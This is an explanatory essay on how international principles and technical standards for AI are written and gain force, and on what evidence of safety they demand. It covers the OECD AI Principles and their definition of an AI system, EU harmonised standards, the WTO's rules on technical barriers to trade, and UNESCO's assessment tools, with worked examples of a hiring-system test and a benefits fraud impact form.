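# Standards as instruments of AI governance: how international principles and technical standards set the evidence and safety checks expected of AI

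## What standards are and how they come to demand evidence

A standard is an agreed written statement of what should be done or met. Engineers have long used standards to fix the size of screws and the strength of boilers, and in recent years governments and standards bodies have written them for artificial intelligence. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition includes no obligation to follow the document, so compliance is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it.

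Standards matter in AI because the laws tend to be broadly worded. A statute may require developers to manage risk without specifying what they must measure, document or show to an inspector. Standards supply many of these details, so the people who write them decide much of what counts as evidence that an AI system is safe.

### Kinds of standard

Documents called standards vary greatly in how much they specify. Intergovernmental recommendations are the most general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, issued one in 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. Such texts are not legally binding, but the OECD describes them as a political commitment that adhering states are expected to do their best to carry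 out.

A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for what, how staff record and review risks, and how the organisation corrects its mistakes. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published in 2023. It sets no minimum performance for the product, so a company can meet the standard and still sell a mediocre product.

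Product requirements apply to the product itself. The European Commission has asked European standards bodies for specifications on the accuracy, robustness and event logging of AI systems, according to *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, its question-and-answer page on standards for the EU's AI Act. Test method standards are narrower still. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, sets out ways to measure how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes, but does not set a minimum acceptable score.

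Vocabulary standards define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989, also from 2022, does for AI. Definitions matter because a law's definition of "AI system" determines which products the law covers. Countries also agree most easily on definitions. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by the secretariat of the World Trade Organization, describes a debate among scholars over whether international standards can handle ethical values at all, given how much these vary between societies. Some of those scholars think standards on terms and concepts pose less difficulty.

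### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the general term for checking against a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and classifies it by who carries it out.

When a developer tests its own model, the assessment is first-party, and the developer's statement of the result is a declaration. Under the ISO/IEC definition, work by an external body still counts as first-party if that body acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. AI developers often pay outside experts to attack a model and look for faults before release, and this testing is also first-party if the developer controls it.

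Second-party assessment is a check by a customer, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool before buying it. ISO/IEC puts government purchasers, consumer groups and regulators enforcing product law in the same category, because they all represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Its written statement that the requirements are met is called a certificate. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, considers third-party testing appropriate where the risks of non-compliance are high, or where the market or a regulation demands it.

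Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, confirming that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial in a specific kind of work. Outside firms issue what people often call "ISO certification"; ISO itself issues no certificates. Anyone can complain to these firms about a false claim. The firms do not have to be accredited. ISO advises buyers to look for accreditation, but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A reader who sees "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" therefore needs to know who issued the certificate, who, if anyone, accredited the issuer, and which parts of the company the certificate covers.

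How a claim is checked matters as much as who checks it. Testing follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object being assessed. An audit gathers information and compares it with the requirements, so an auditor can assess a management system using only records and interviews, without running the model. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a statement about past results is true, for instance that a model refused 95% of the dangerous requests in a March test. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for instance that the model will be safe in a pharmacy. The March result may be very weak evidence that the model will be safe in a pharmacy.

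ISO/IEC also warns that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. The issuer keeps the statement valid through repeated checks and can suspend or withdraw it. Because AI models change often, the interval between those checks may matter more than the first certificate.

### How a voluntary text gains force

Lawmakers can copy the OECD's definition of an AI system into law. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use the definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. Once the definition is in a statute, it binds people in that jurisdiction, and a later OECD revision does not change the statute.

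European law more often leaves the standard outside the statute and gives it a legal effect. Since 1985, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in reply to a complaint, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who meets the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. This shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product must show what is wrong with it. The AI Act's wording, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

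Harmonised standards are voluntary in law, but a provider that applies none has more to write and less certainty. Annex IV, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, requires such a provider to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead.

Some American state statutes instead give a company a full or partial legal defence if it followed a named framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This defence helps a company once someone has brought a case against it, whereas the European presumption already helps when the company puts its product on the market.

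Even where no law requires it, a government department or a bank can make meeting a standard a condition of a tender, and a supplier that cannot produce the certificate loses the sale. This may be the hardest form of compulsion small suppliers face, because they cannot appeal when a customer goes elsewhere. Public reporting puts gentler pressure on companies. Under the reporting framework of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, AI companies publish answers to a common set of questions, and readers can compare the answers and see which companies gave none.

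The last route is through the courts. In a negligence case, a judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an accepted standard is evidence of what careful people in the trade do, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that followed every published standard could still lose if a better safety test was cheap and well known.

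### How standards cross borders

Trade law gives international standards influence over mandatory regulations. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. Under Article 2.4, however, when a WTO member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the member must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. Article 5.4 has a similar rule for conformity assessment procedures.

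A member need not follow an international standard that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. If a member follows the standard in pursuit of an objective the agreement names, such as safety, its regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut this. If a member's regulation departs from the standard and may significantly affect trade, the member has to give notice of the draft and take comments into account.

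The agreement counts a standards body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO and the IEC qualify. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees writing the AI Act's harmonised standards, are regional, so their work creates no comparable duty for Japan or Brazil. Because ISO standards can create that duty, governments have a reason to send experts to ISO committees even when they don't plan to use the resulting standards at home. The agreement also leaves room for dispute over when an international standard is good enough. The Commission considers the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management that the AI Act requires, and has ordered a separate European standard. Its stated reason concerns the Act, not trade law, but is of a kind that Article 2.4 allows.

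It is uncertain how far any of this binds AI. The agreement covers products but not services, and much AI reaches its users as an online service. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, argues that the agreement's rules presuppose tangible goods that stay the same after sale, whereas AI systems often change. Governments have nonetheless acted as if the agreement applied. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in 2021, and China raised a formal concern with eight points, including that the draft defined AI systems too broadly. The EU's representative answered that the definition overlapped with the OECD's. Lachmann (2025), who studied 47 such concerns about digital products in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, judges that the exchange clarified the EU's position without changing it much, since the final definition stayed broad.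 A formal dispute might not have achieved more, because a losing government can leave a case pending by appealing to the WTO's appeal body, which no longer functions. In practice, governments seem to use the trade rule mainly as an argument. If they have borrowed an international text, they can point to it when a trading partner complains. Government purchasing falls under a separate WTO treaty, so a ministry that writes a standard into a tender does not have to satisfy Article 2.4.

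Rules can spread abroad through markets, without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this in 2012, as *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* records. A company that sells in the EU must meet EU rules there. If running two versions of a product costs more than applying the strict rules everywhere, the company does the latter, and customers in other countries get the European protections without a law of their own. Other states may also copy the European law, sometimes because companies already comply with it.

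The market version depends on how easily a company can make a separate version of its product for Europe. A developer that trains one large model for the whole world gains little by testing it only for Europeans. A seller of recruitment software can more easily switch off a feature for its European customers. Paperwork is the easiest to keep separate, since a company can prepare a file for EU inspectors and show it to nobody else. Researchers disagree about how large the effect will be in AI. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it in 2022 for parts of the EU's regime, while Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted that the Act would have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

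### One requirement, from principle to test record

Almost everyone agrees that developers should test an AI system before release, but this agreement settles much less than it seems to. A system that ranks job applicants, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk, shows where the remaining decisions are made as the requirement becomes more specific.

The OECD Recommendation sets out the principle that AI systems should function appropriately in normal use and foreseeable misuse and "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Its definition of the AI lifecycle includes testing as one of several phases. States that adhere to the Recommendation have agreed that developers are responsible for safety and that the standard is reasonableness, but not on who should test systems, when, or for what.

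Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, obliges providers of high-risk systems to test them before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must therefore set the pass mark before they run the test, but the Act gives no number for it. The Act also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges, though in the first instance the provider does.

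A technical standard can specify the test method, including which errors to count, how to draw the sample and how to report uncertainty, and it may also set the pass mark. China's security standard for generative AI sets numerical pass marks, but many other texts leave them to the developer.

What remains falls to the people who plan the test, and it can decide the outcome. Suppose the provider of the ranking system resolves in advance that it must wrongly reject fewer than 5% of qualified applicants, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. The team tries the system on 200 qualified applicants and it rejects 8 of them, or 4%. That looks like a pass. With so small a sample, however, the upper limit of the estimate is

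$$0.04 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{200}} \approx 0.063,$$

or 6.3%, and the system fails. With 2,000 applicants and 80 wrong rejections the rate is still 4%, but the upper limit drops to about 4.7% and the system passes. Had the team written "an observed rate below 5%" into its plan, both tests would have counted as passes. Neither the OECD principle nor Article 9 chooses between these plans.

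An outsider can see which choice the team made by reading the test record. Annex IV requires the provider to document the testing procedures and data, the metrics, and why those metrics suit the system, and to keep the test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector who has this file, rather than only a certificate or a declaration, can ask why the sample had 200 people.

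### Five questions to put to a standard

The same questions apply to a principle that ministers have signed and to a test protocol that engineers have drafted:

1. Who wrote it?
2. What evidence does it ask for?
3. Who checks that evidence?
4. What follows if the evidence is missing?
5. How did it gain force outside the place where it was written?

None of the answers establishes that a standard works. Adoption on paper is the easiest effect to measure, by counting adhering governments, certificates or published reports. Changes in practice are harder to observe, such as a developer adding a test it would otherwise have skipped or holding back a release because the system failed a test. A gain in safety means that fewer people are harmed than would have been without the standard, which signatures and certificates cannot show.

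## The OECD AI Principles: a definition and a duty to manage risk that passed into law

The OECD's Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to set up a group of experts. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's final paper to draft the Recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019.

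Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 there were 46, according to the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024): all 38 OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. China, India and Russia were not among them, but they belong to the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders took up a version of the principles in June 2019. The implementation report says the leaders "endorsed" this version, while the OECD's background note to the Recommendation uses the weaker word "welcomed", which does not commit them to anything.

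Five principles apply to the organisations and people who develop or run AI systems. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five further recommendations are for governments, which should invest in research, foster access to data and computing, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and co-operate internationally. As part of that co-operation, governments should also promote global technical standards for AI, which means the ministers expected other bodies to supply the detail.

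### What the principles require as evidence

Under the transparency principle, developers and operators should give "meaningful information" about what an AI system can and cannot do, and should tell people when they are dealing with such a system, including at work. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain language which data, factors or logic led to a decision. Anyone harmed by the decision should get enough information to challenge it. For example, an applicant rejected by ranking software could ask what had counted against her. The developer could reply that its kind of model does not allow such an explanation, and the Recommendation gives nobody the authority to overrule that answer.

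The robustness principle calls for AI systems to operate safely but leaves others to decide how to test for this. Since the May 2024 revision, it also calls for people to be able to override a system that goes wrong, repair it or safely take it out of service, but it does not require anyone to test before release whether the system can be shut down.

Of the OECD principles, the accountability principle comes closest to specifying which records to keep. Developers and operators should ensure the "traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later analyse the system's outputs and answer inquiries. They should also manage risk systematically throughout the system's life. To follow this fully, a team would need to record where the training data came from, who approved the release, which risks it saw and what it did about them. The principle doesn't specify how long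 to keep these records, who may read them or how much risk may remain.

Most of these duties apply only as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art". The second qualification could make the principles stricter over time without revision, because a test that was experimental in 2019 may be routine now. But the OECD has left most of the work of defining the state of the art to technical standards and regulators.

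### The definition and its copies

Lawmakers have copied the Recommendation's definition of an AI system more closely than any other part of it. The 2019 version listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. Chatbots and image generators did not fit this list well, so the OECD Council added "content" in November 2023.

The Council made other changes too, and *What is AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why. The Council removed the 2019 version's reference to "human-defined" objectives, because a language model may pick up objectives that are implicit in its training data, and its engineers may not know what they are. The new version also says that a system "infers" how to generate outputs, which is meant to cover building the model as well as using it. It adds "adaptiveness" because some systems go on learning after release. The article points out that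 such learning complicates safety evidence, since the developer's original assurances may no longer hold after a system changes, and assuring every future version is much harder than assuring one fixed product. Automated tests at each change would help somewhat.

Lawmakers have borrowed from both versions. The table compares them with the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI law (in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025), and the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a federal statute that mainly organises research.

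| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act 2024 | South Korea 2025 | US statute 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | machine-based | machine-based | machine-based | "AI-based" | machine-based |
| Objectives | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | "given" | human-defined |
| Infers its outputs | no | yes | yes | yes | formulates options by "model inference" |
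| Lists "content" as an output | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Environment | real or virtual | physical or virtual | physical or virtual | real and virtual | real or virtual |
| Autonomy | designed for varying levels | levels vary | designed for varying levels | various levels | not mentioned |
| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | levels vary | "may exhibit" it | various levels | not mentioned |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, copied the OECD definition most closely. Its 2024 convention on AI uses the 2023 wording almost unchanged, with "may" instead of "can" in the phrase about outputs influencing an environment.

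The EU's drafters took most of the OECD's 2023 wording but kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped. They also made autonomy part of the definition itself, whereas in the OECD text it appears in a separate sentence about how systems differ. A company could therefore argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the AI Act.

Korea's legislature mixed the two versions and made a larger change by defining "AI" as well as "AI system". The OECD's members had decided from the outset to define only "AI system" because they found "AI" itself too elusive. The Korean act describes an AI system as "AI-based" and defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment. Whether a program counts therefore depends partly on a comparison with the human mind, which the OECD had avoided.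 *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes the definition's breadth and urges the National Assembly to narrow the term to systems that pose new problems of governance. The OECD wording is just as broad, and *What is AI?* advises anyone who applies it to add narrowing criteria where the context calls for them. The Korean act does some of this with a separate category of "high-impact AI", which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care.

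The American statute still uses the OECD's 2019 definition, although the OECD has since revised it. Congress also included a longer account by the OECD's expert group of how a system perceives its environment, builds models of it and uses them to formulate options. The statute refers to "human-defined" objectives and doesn't mention content. Courts would probably find that a chatbot makes predictions and is therefore covered, but the OECD's revision was meant to remove any need to argue the point.

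### When a duty depends on telling a model from a system

The most thorough study of how these definitions spread is *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026). They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They conclude that most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's, which draw on a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They also argue that the OECD's ambiguities spread along with its wording, especially in the word "model".

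In 2019 the OECD's expert group used "model" for a representation of the system's surroundings, like a map that a robot consults. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into actions. In 2022 the OECD simplified its scheme by merging the two under the name "AI model", so the term now covers both the representation and the logic that chooses actions. Its 2024 memorandum on the revised definition then described a model as a core component that makes inferences, as a representation, and as any function from inputs to outputs.

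The conclusion that most definitions go back to the OECD needs some caution. Sun and colleagues searched only for academic papers in English, and they acknowledge that their material leans towards Europe and OECD members, where borrowing from the OECD is most likely. They could see many ISO standards only in previews or excerpts. They also report that ISO and the IEC took their definition of "model" from their own earlier standards. The problem with "model" nonetheless appears in legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines an "artificial intelligence model" using the OECD's phrases about objectives, inference and environments, although those phrases describe a system.

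This looseness did little harm in the Recommendation, because the OECD deliberately kept questions of liability out of its definition. It matters more in EU law, because the AI Act gives one set of duties to providers of high-risk systems and another to providers of general-purpose models, but does not define "AI model" on its own. A recital says only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

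Suppose a firm uses another company's general-purpose model to build software that ranks job applicants. It writes standing instructions for the model, connects a database of job descriptions, and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on past hiring decisions. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is the model plus an interface and everything else around it. Under that definition, the adapter is part of the model, but the instructions and the database are only part of the system. Only the adapter, then, could mean that the firm has made a new model and taken on a model provider's duties.

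Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a modification that uses a third of the computation of the original training may count as a new model. Sun and colleagues doubt that computation is the right test, since a little extra training can be enough to get round a model's safety guardrails. A firm could therefore undo the original developer's safety work while staying far below the threshold.

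Their own definition is also unclear about filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Developers often add these filters, and many are themselves trained. In one part of the paper, a trained filter may count as part of the model because it has trained parameters, but another part treats filters as part of the system. If the model and the product come from different companies, it is unclear which of them has to test the filter.

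The same dispute has already reached a criminal court. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at what the developers had added, including their instructions to the model and their safety settings, and held them responsible. It did so without an agreed definition, and Sun and colleagues claim only that clearer terms would help courts sort the evidence. The US settlement of a civil case against Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, also distinguished between components. It restricted access to the company's database of faces but left the company free to sell the algorithm.

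### Guidance on what companies should record

The Principles contain little detail on which records a company should keep. The OECD has tried to fill this gap with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), published on 19 February 2026. The guidance connects the AI Principles with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976. It is voluntary and covers companies that build or use AI systems, as well as suppliers of data, computing and money.

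The guidance has six steps. Its examples are suggestions, but a company that followed them would hold roughly these records:

1. **Put responsible conduct into policy and management:** a written policy, the names of the senior managers responsible, thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and an inventory of AI systems.
2. **Identify and assess harms:** a screening questionnaire for each new system, test reports for the riskier ones, and a reasoned ranking of risks by severity and likelihood.
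3. **Stop, prevent and reduce harms:** a plan of action, a response plan for failures after release, and documentation of data sources, code and known limitations.
4. **Track the results:** the test sets and metrics used, incident records and the findings of audits.
5. **Communicate:** a public account of the main risks, how the company ranked them and what it did about them, including details of its tests.
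6. **Provide remedy:** a way for people to complain, and a record of what the company did for those it harmed, whether that was an apology, compensation or the withdrawal of the system.

How much a company has to do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is only linked to it through a business partner. In one of the guidance's examples, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and moods. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for illegal union-busting, uses it to find and dismiss employees who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because it left out adequate safeguards and its customer's record made the abuse likely. The seller would not have contributed if it had supplied the same software to a university for a study and the university had then monitored its own staff without their consent, because it could not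 have foreseen this. A seller therefore has good reason to keep evidence that it looked into its customers.

Nobody routinely checks these records. But the guidance links the AI Principles to a complaints procedure, which they previously lacked. Each government that adheres to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints that a company has breached them. A trade union, a campaign group or an affected person can bring a case. If the office accepts the case, it offers mediation and at the end publishes a statement, which may include recommendations. It cannot fine the company or force it to take part. A complaint must be based on the Guidelines, and the new guidance can help the office decide what they require of an AI company. If a company has no records to show, the likely penalty is an embarrassing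 statement. The OECD notes that lawmakers increasingly write this kind of due diligence into law, but it warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for compliance.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed with the guidance, mainly because it does not set out the wide range of harms that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar objection. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says that this will keep the guidance from going out of date. The guidance does list some high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, including recruitment and predictive policing. But each company identifies its own priority risks, which weakens the complaints procedure, because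 a complainant has a harder case if no official text says that the company should have considered the harm.

OECD Watch also regrets that the guidance is not more explicit about the gaps in other AI standards, particularly on consulting the people affected and on remedy. Some of these gaps are visible in the guidance's crosswalks, which match each step to provisions in other frameworks. The crosswalk for remedy has no entry for the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or South Korea's law. The OECD's voluntary text is therefore more demanding on remedy than several better-known instruments, and OECD Watch credits it with covering what many parallel laws and standards miss.

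### How far the OECD's influence can be verified

The OECD's 2024 implementation report concludes that governments are carrying out the Recommendation. Its evidence comes mostly from those governments. Twice a year, officials in about 70 jurisdictions report their AI policies to an OECD database, and for the report the OECD also sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its AI working party. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, and 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries had one in 2017.

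These figures show a great deal of activity, but not that the Recommendation caused it. Governments had other reasons to write AI strategies after 2017, and the recommendations to governments are so broad that almost any strategy will match some of them. A plan to fund research and train programmers counts as implementation even if the OECD text had no influence on it. Adhering countries and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about 7 for each of the other jurisdictions, but they are also richer on average and have an interest in appearing diligent to the OECD. The OECD says that few countries have mechanisms to monitor and evaluate their strategies.

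The definition is better evidence because readers can compare the texts directly. The phrases in the table are too distinctive to match by coincidence, and some borrowers name their source, as NIST does in its risk framework. But influence ran in both directions. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 already listed "content" among the outputs of an AI system, two and a half years before the OECD did. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD's memorandum says that the 2023 revision was meant to support alignment with definitions then being discussed in the EU. The OECD and the EU seem to have worked towards a common text, which other lawmakers could then copy from either.

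The duty to manage risk is harder to trace. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, much as the accountability principle recommends, and the OECD's crosswalks list related duties in Articles 32 and 34 of the Korean act. But ISO first published its general risk management guidelines, ISO 31000, in 2009, about ten years before the Recommendation, so legislators could have taken the idea from there. The Recommendation probably helped make the idea uncontroversial among governments, but no document in the OECD's account shows that a parliament took the duty from it.

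There is even less evidence on companies. Apart from the reports that some AI developers file with the OECD under the G7's framework, the best figure in the OECD's publications comes from the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies. In 2023 it found that only 47 of the 150 technology companies it assessed had published AI principles. Fourteen of the 47 had done so after investors pressed them.

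## The UNESCO Recommendation: assessing countries and assessing projects

China, India and Russia have not signed up to the OECD Principles, but all three belong to the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with the approval of all 193 states that were then members. The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs and is much longer than the OECD Principles.

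The UNESCO Recommendation, like the OECD's, is intergovernmental and not a treaty. Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. Most of its paragraphs set out what governments should do, but it also gives responsibilities to "AI actors", who include companies, researchers and users.

### What the member states agreed

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Several of its ten principles resemble the OECD's, such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, while others separately cover privacy, sustainability, human oversight, public literacy in AI and proportionality. Proportionality means that anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the aim is legitimate, that the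 method suits the aim and rests on sound science, and that the use does not violate human rights. Public authorities should also consider whether AI is appropriate at all, so a ministry may decide not to buy a system.

The Recommendation turns its principles into tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development co-operation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health. Some tasks are specific. For example, governments should not give AI systems legal personality, and should make sure that people can refuse to deal with a system that imitates a human. A developer in a country with ethical standards for AI should also respect them when it exports to a country without any. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that exporters would follow the standards out of conscience rather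 than to save money.

The Recommendation gives little detail on safety evidence. It calls on developers to "broadly" test systems that may endanger human rights before release, in real-world conditions if necessary, but sets no test method or pass mark. It instead calls on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". UNESCO's drafters also declined to give a single definition of AI because they thought it would have to change with the technology. Legislators therefore had no UNESCO definition to copy, whereas they did copy the OECD's.

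The best-known sentence in the Recommendation is "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* described the sentence as a ban and quoted a UNESCO official, Gabriela Ramos, who called such technologies invasive but named no country. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed the language on surveillance and said the European Commission's draft AI Act lacked it.

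Under the Recommendation, AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This falls short of a ban because the text is voluntary. It also defines neither practice, so a government that films every street can claim that its surveillance is targeted. States with very large camera networks approved the sentence along with the other member states, and they may not have expected it to constrain them.

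UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations, at times that the General Conference sets, but attaches no penalty to a late or empty report. Under the Recommendation, states should monitor their AI policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions. The Recommendation also commits UNESCO to producing two tools to help them, one for assessing a country and one for assessing a single project.

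### Assessing a country

The tool for countries is a long questionnaire with instructions, published as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (UNESCO, 2023). UNESCO's staff drafted it with a group of more than 20 experts. After five general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI, it covers five dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what the assessors record |
|---|---|
| Legal | Whether the country has an AI strategy with a budget, a data protection law and rules for buying AI; whether regulators or courts can demand information about how a system works |
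| Social and cultural | The gap between men and women in internet use; public trust in AI; whether there is data to train AI in indigenous languages |
| Scientific and educational | Spending on research; publications on AI ethics per head; university courses |
| Economic | The share of job vacancies that require AI skills; high-tech exports |
| Technical and infrastructural | Access to electricity; the distance to the nearest data centre; whether the country takes part in ISO/IEC standards work |

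Some indicators are numbers, which the assessors mostly take from existing international databases. Others require a written answer and a link to the relevant law or policy. Many of the questions about laws are followed by one about whether anyone has assessed how well the law works. This follow-up is useful because a country can pass a data protection law and never enforce it.

UNESCO's plan for carrying out the assessment is flexible, but typically has these steps:

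1. UNESCO secures the support of senior politicians, so that ministries will answer the assessors' questions.
2. A national team forms, with members from UNESCO, several ministries, universities, civil society and companies.
3. A consultant or research organisation gathers the answers and co-ordinates the team.
4. Halfway through, the team meets to discuss what is missing and may turn to the senior officials for data that is hard to get.
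5. The team presents a draft to a wider audience and discusses whether the country should adopt the tool for assessing projects.
6. UNESCO publishes the final report, and the country can return later for a new assessment.

The report describes where the country stands on each dimension and what it is already doing. It also contains a roadmap, drawn up with the government, for building or strengthening institutions. UNESCO stresses that it does not rank countries.

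The consultant is supposed to be independent, but the government sits on the team, supplies much of the evidence and helps to write the roadmap. This co-operation probably gets more data out of ministries than an outside inspection would, but it also makes a harsh report less likely.

### Assessing a project

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems for the state, though developers can use it too. UNESCO chose buyers because public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. ISO/IEC 42001 also includes impact assessment, which the organisation seeking the certificate carries out.

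The officials begin with scoping questions about what problem the system is meant to solve, whether something simpler could solve it, and whether anyone could adapt it for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also cover who has the final say in the project and which groups the system will affect. They then work through the UNESCO principles, including safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight and transparency. For each one, they record the safeguards in place and the good and bad effects they expect.

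The people assessing a project rate the severity of each bad effect on a four-step scale from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic". They also judge how likely it is, who would suffer it and for how long, and how easily those affected could recover. They record how they will respond and what would make them switch the system off.

The team fills in the form in stages. It should answer the questions about purpose and proportionality while the project is still an idea. During the tender, it can send the technical questions to the bidders and use the answers to choose between them, or write requirements into the contract. Once the system is in use, the team should return to the form regularly.

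An invented example shows what a completed form might contain. A ministry handles 200,000 housing benefit claims a year and wants software to pick out claims for a fraud check. The topics come from UNESCO's form, and the answers are illustrative.

| Topic | Answer on the form | Who answers, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Direct investigators to likely fraud. The ministry tried matching claims against tax records, but this missed undeclared tenants. | Ministry, before the tender |
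| Excluded uses | Not social scoring, but another agency could use the scores that way. The contract forbids sharing them. | Ministry, before the tender |
| Affected groups | Claimants, their families and landlords. Recent migrants have the least influence over the design, so the ministry consulted a migrants' association. | Ministry, before the tender; updated later |
| Data | Five years of past investigations, linked to tax and address records. Investigators used to concentrate on certain districts, which may bias the data. | Ministry and supplier, during the tender |
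| Safety | Tested on 20,000 past claims, with a new test every three months. Staff look into any sudden change in the number of flags, which could mean corrupted data. | Supplier during the tender; ministry after launch |
| Fairness | The system wrongly flagged 9% of honest claims from recent migrants and 3.4% of other honest claims. | Supplier, during the tender |
| Oversight | A caseworker reviews each flag and can overrule it. A named director is responsible for the system. | Ministry, before launch |
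| Explanation and appeal | A letter tells the claimant that the ministry used AI and why it is checking the claim. Appeals take at most ten working days. | Ministry, before launch |

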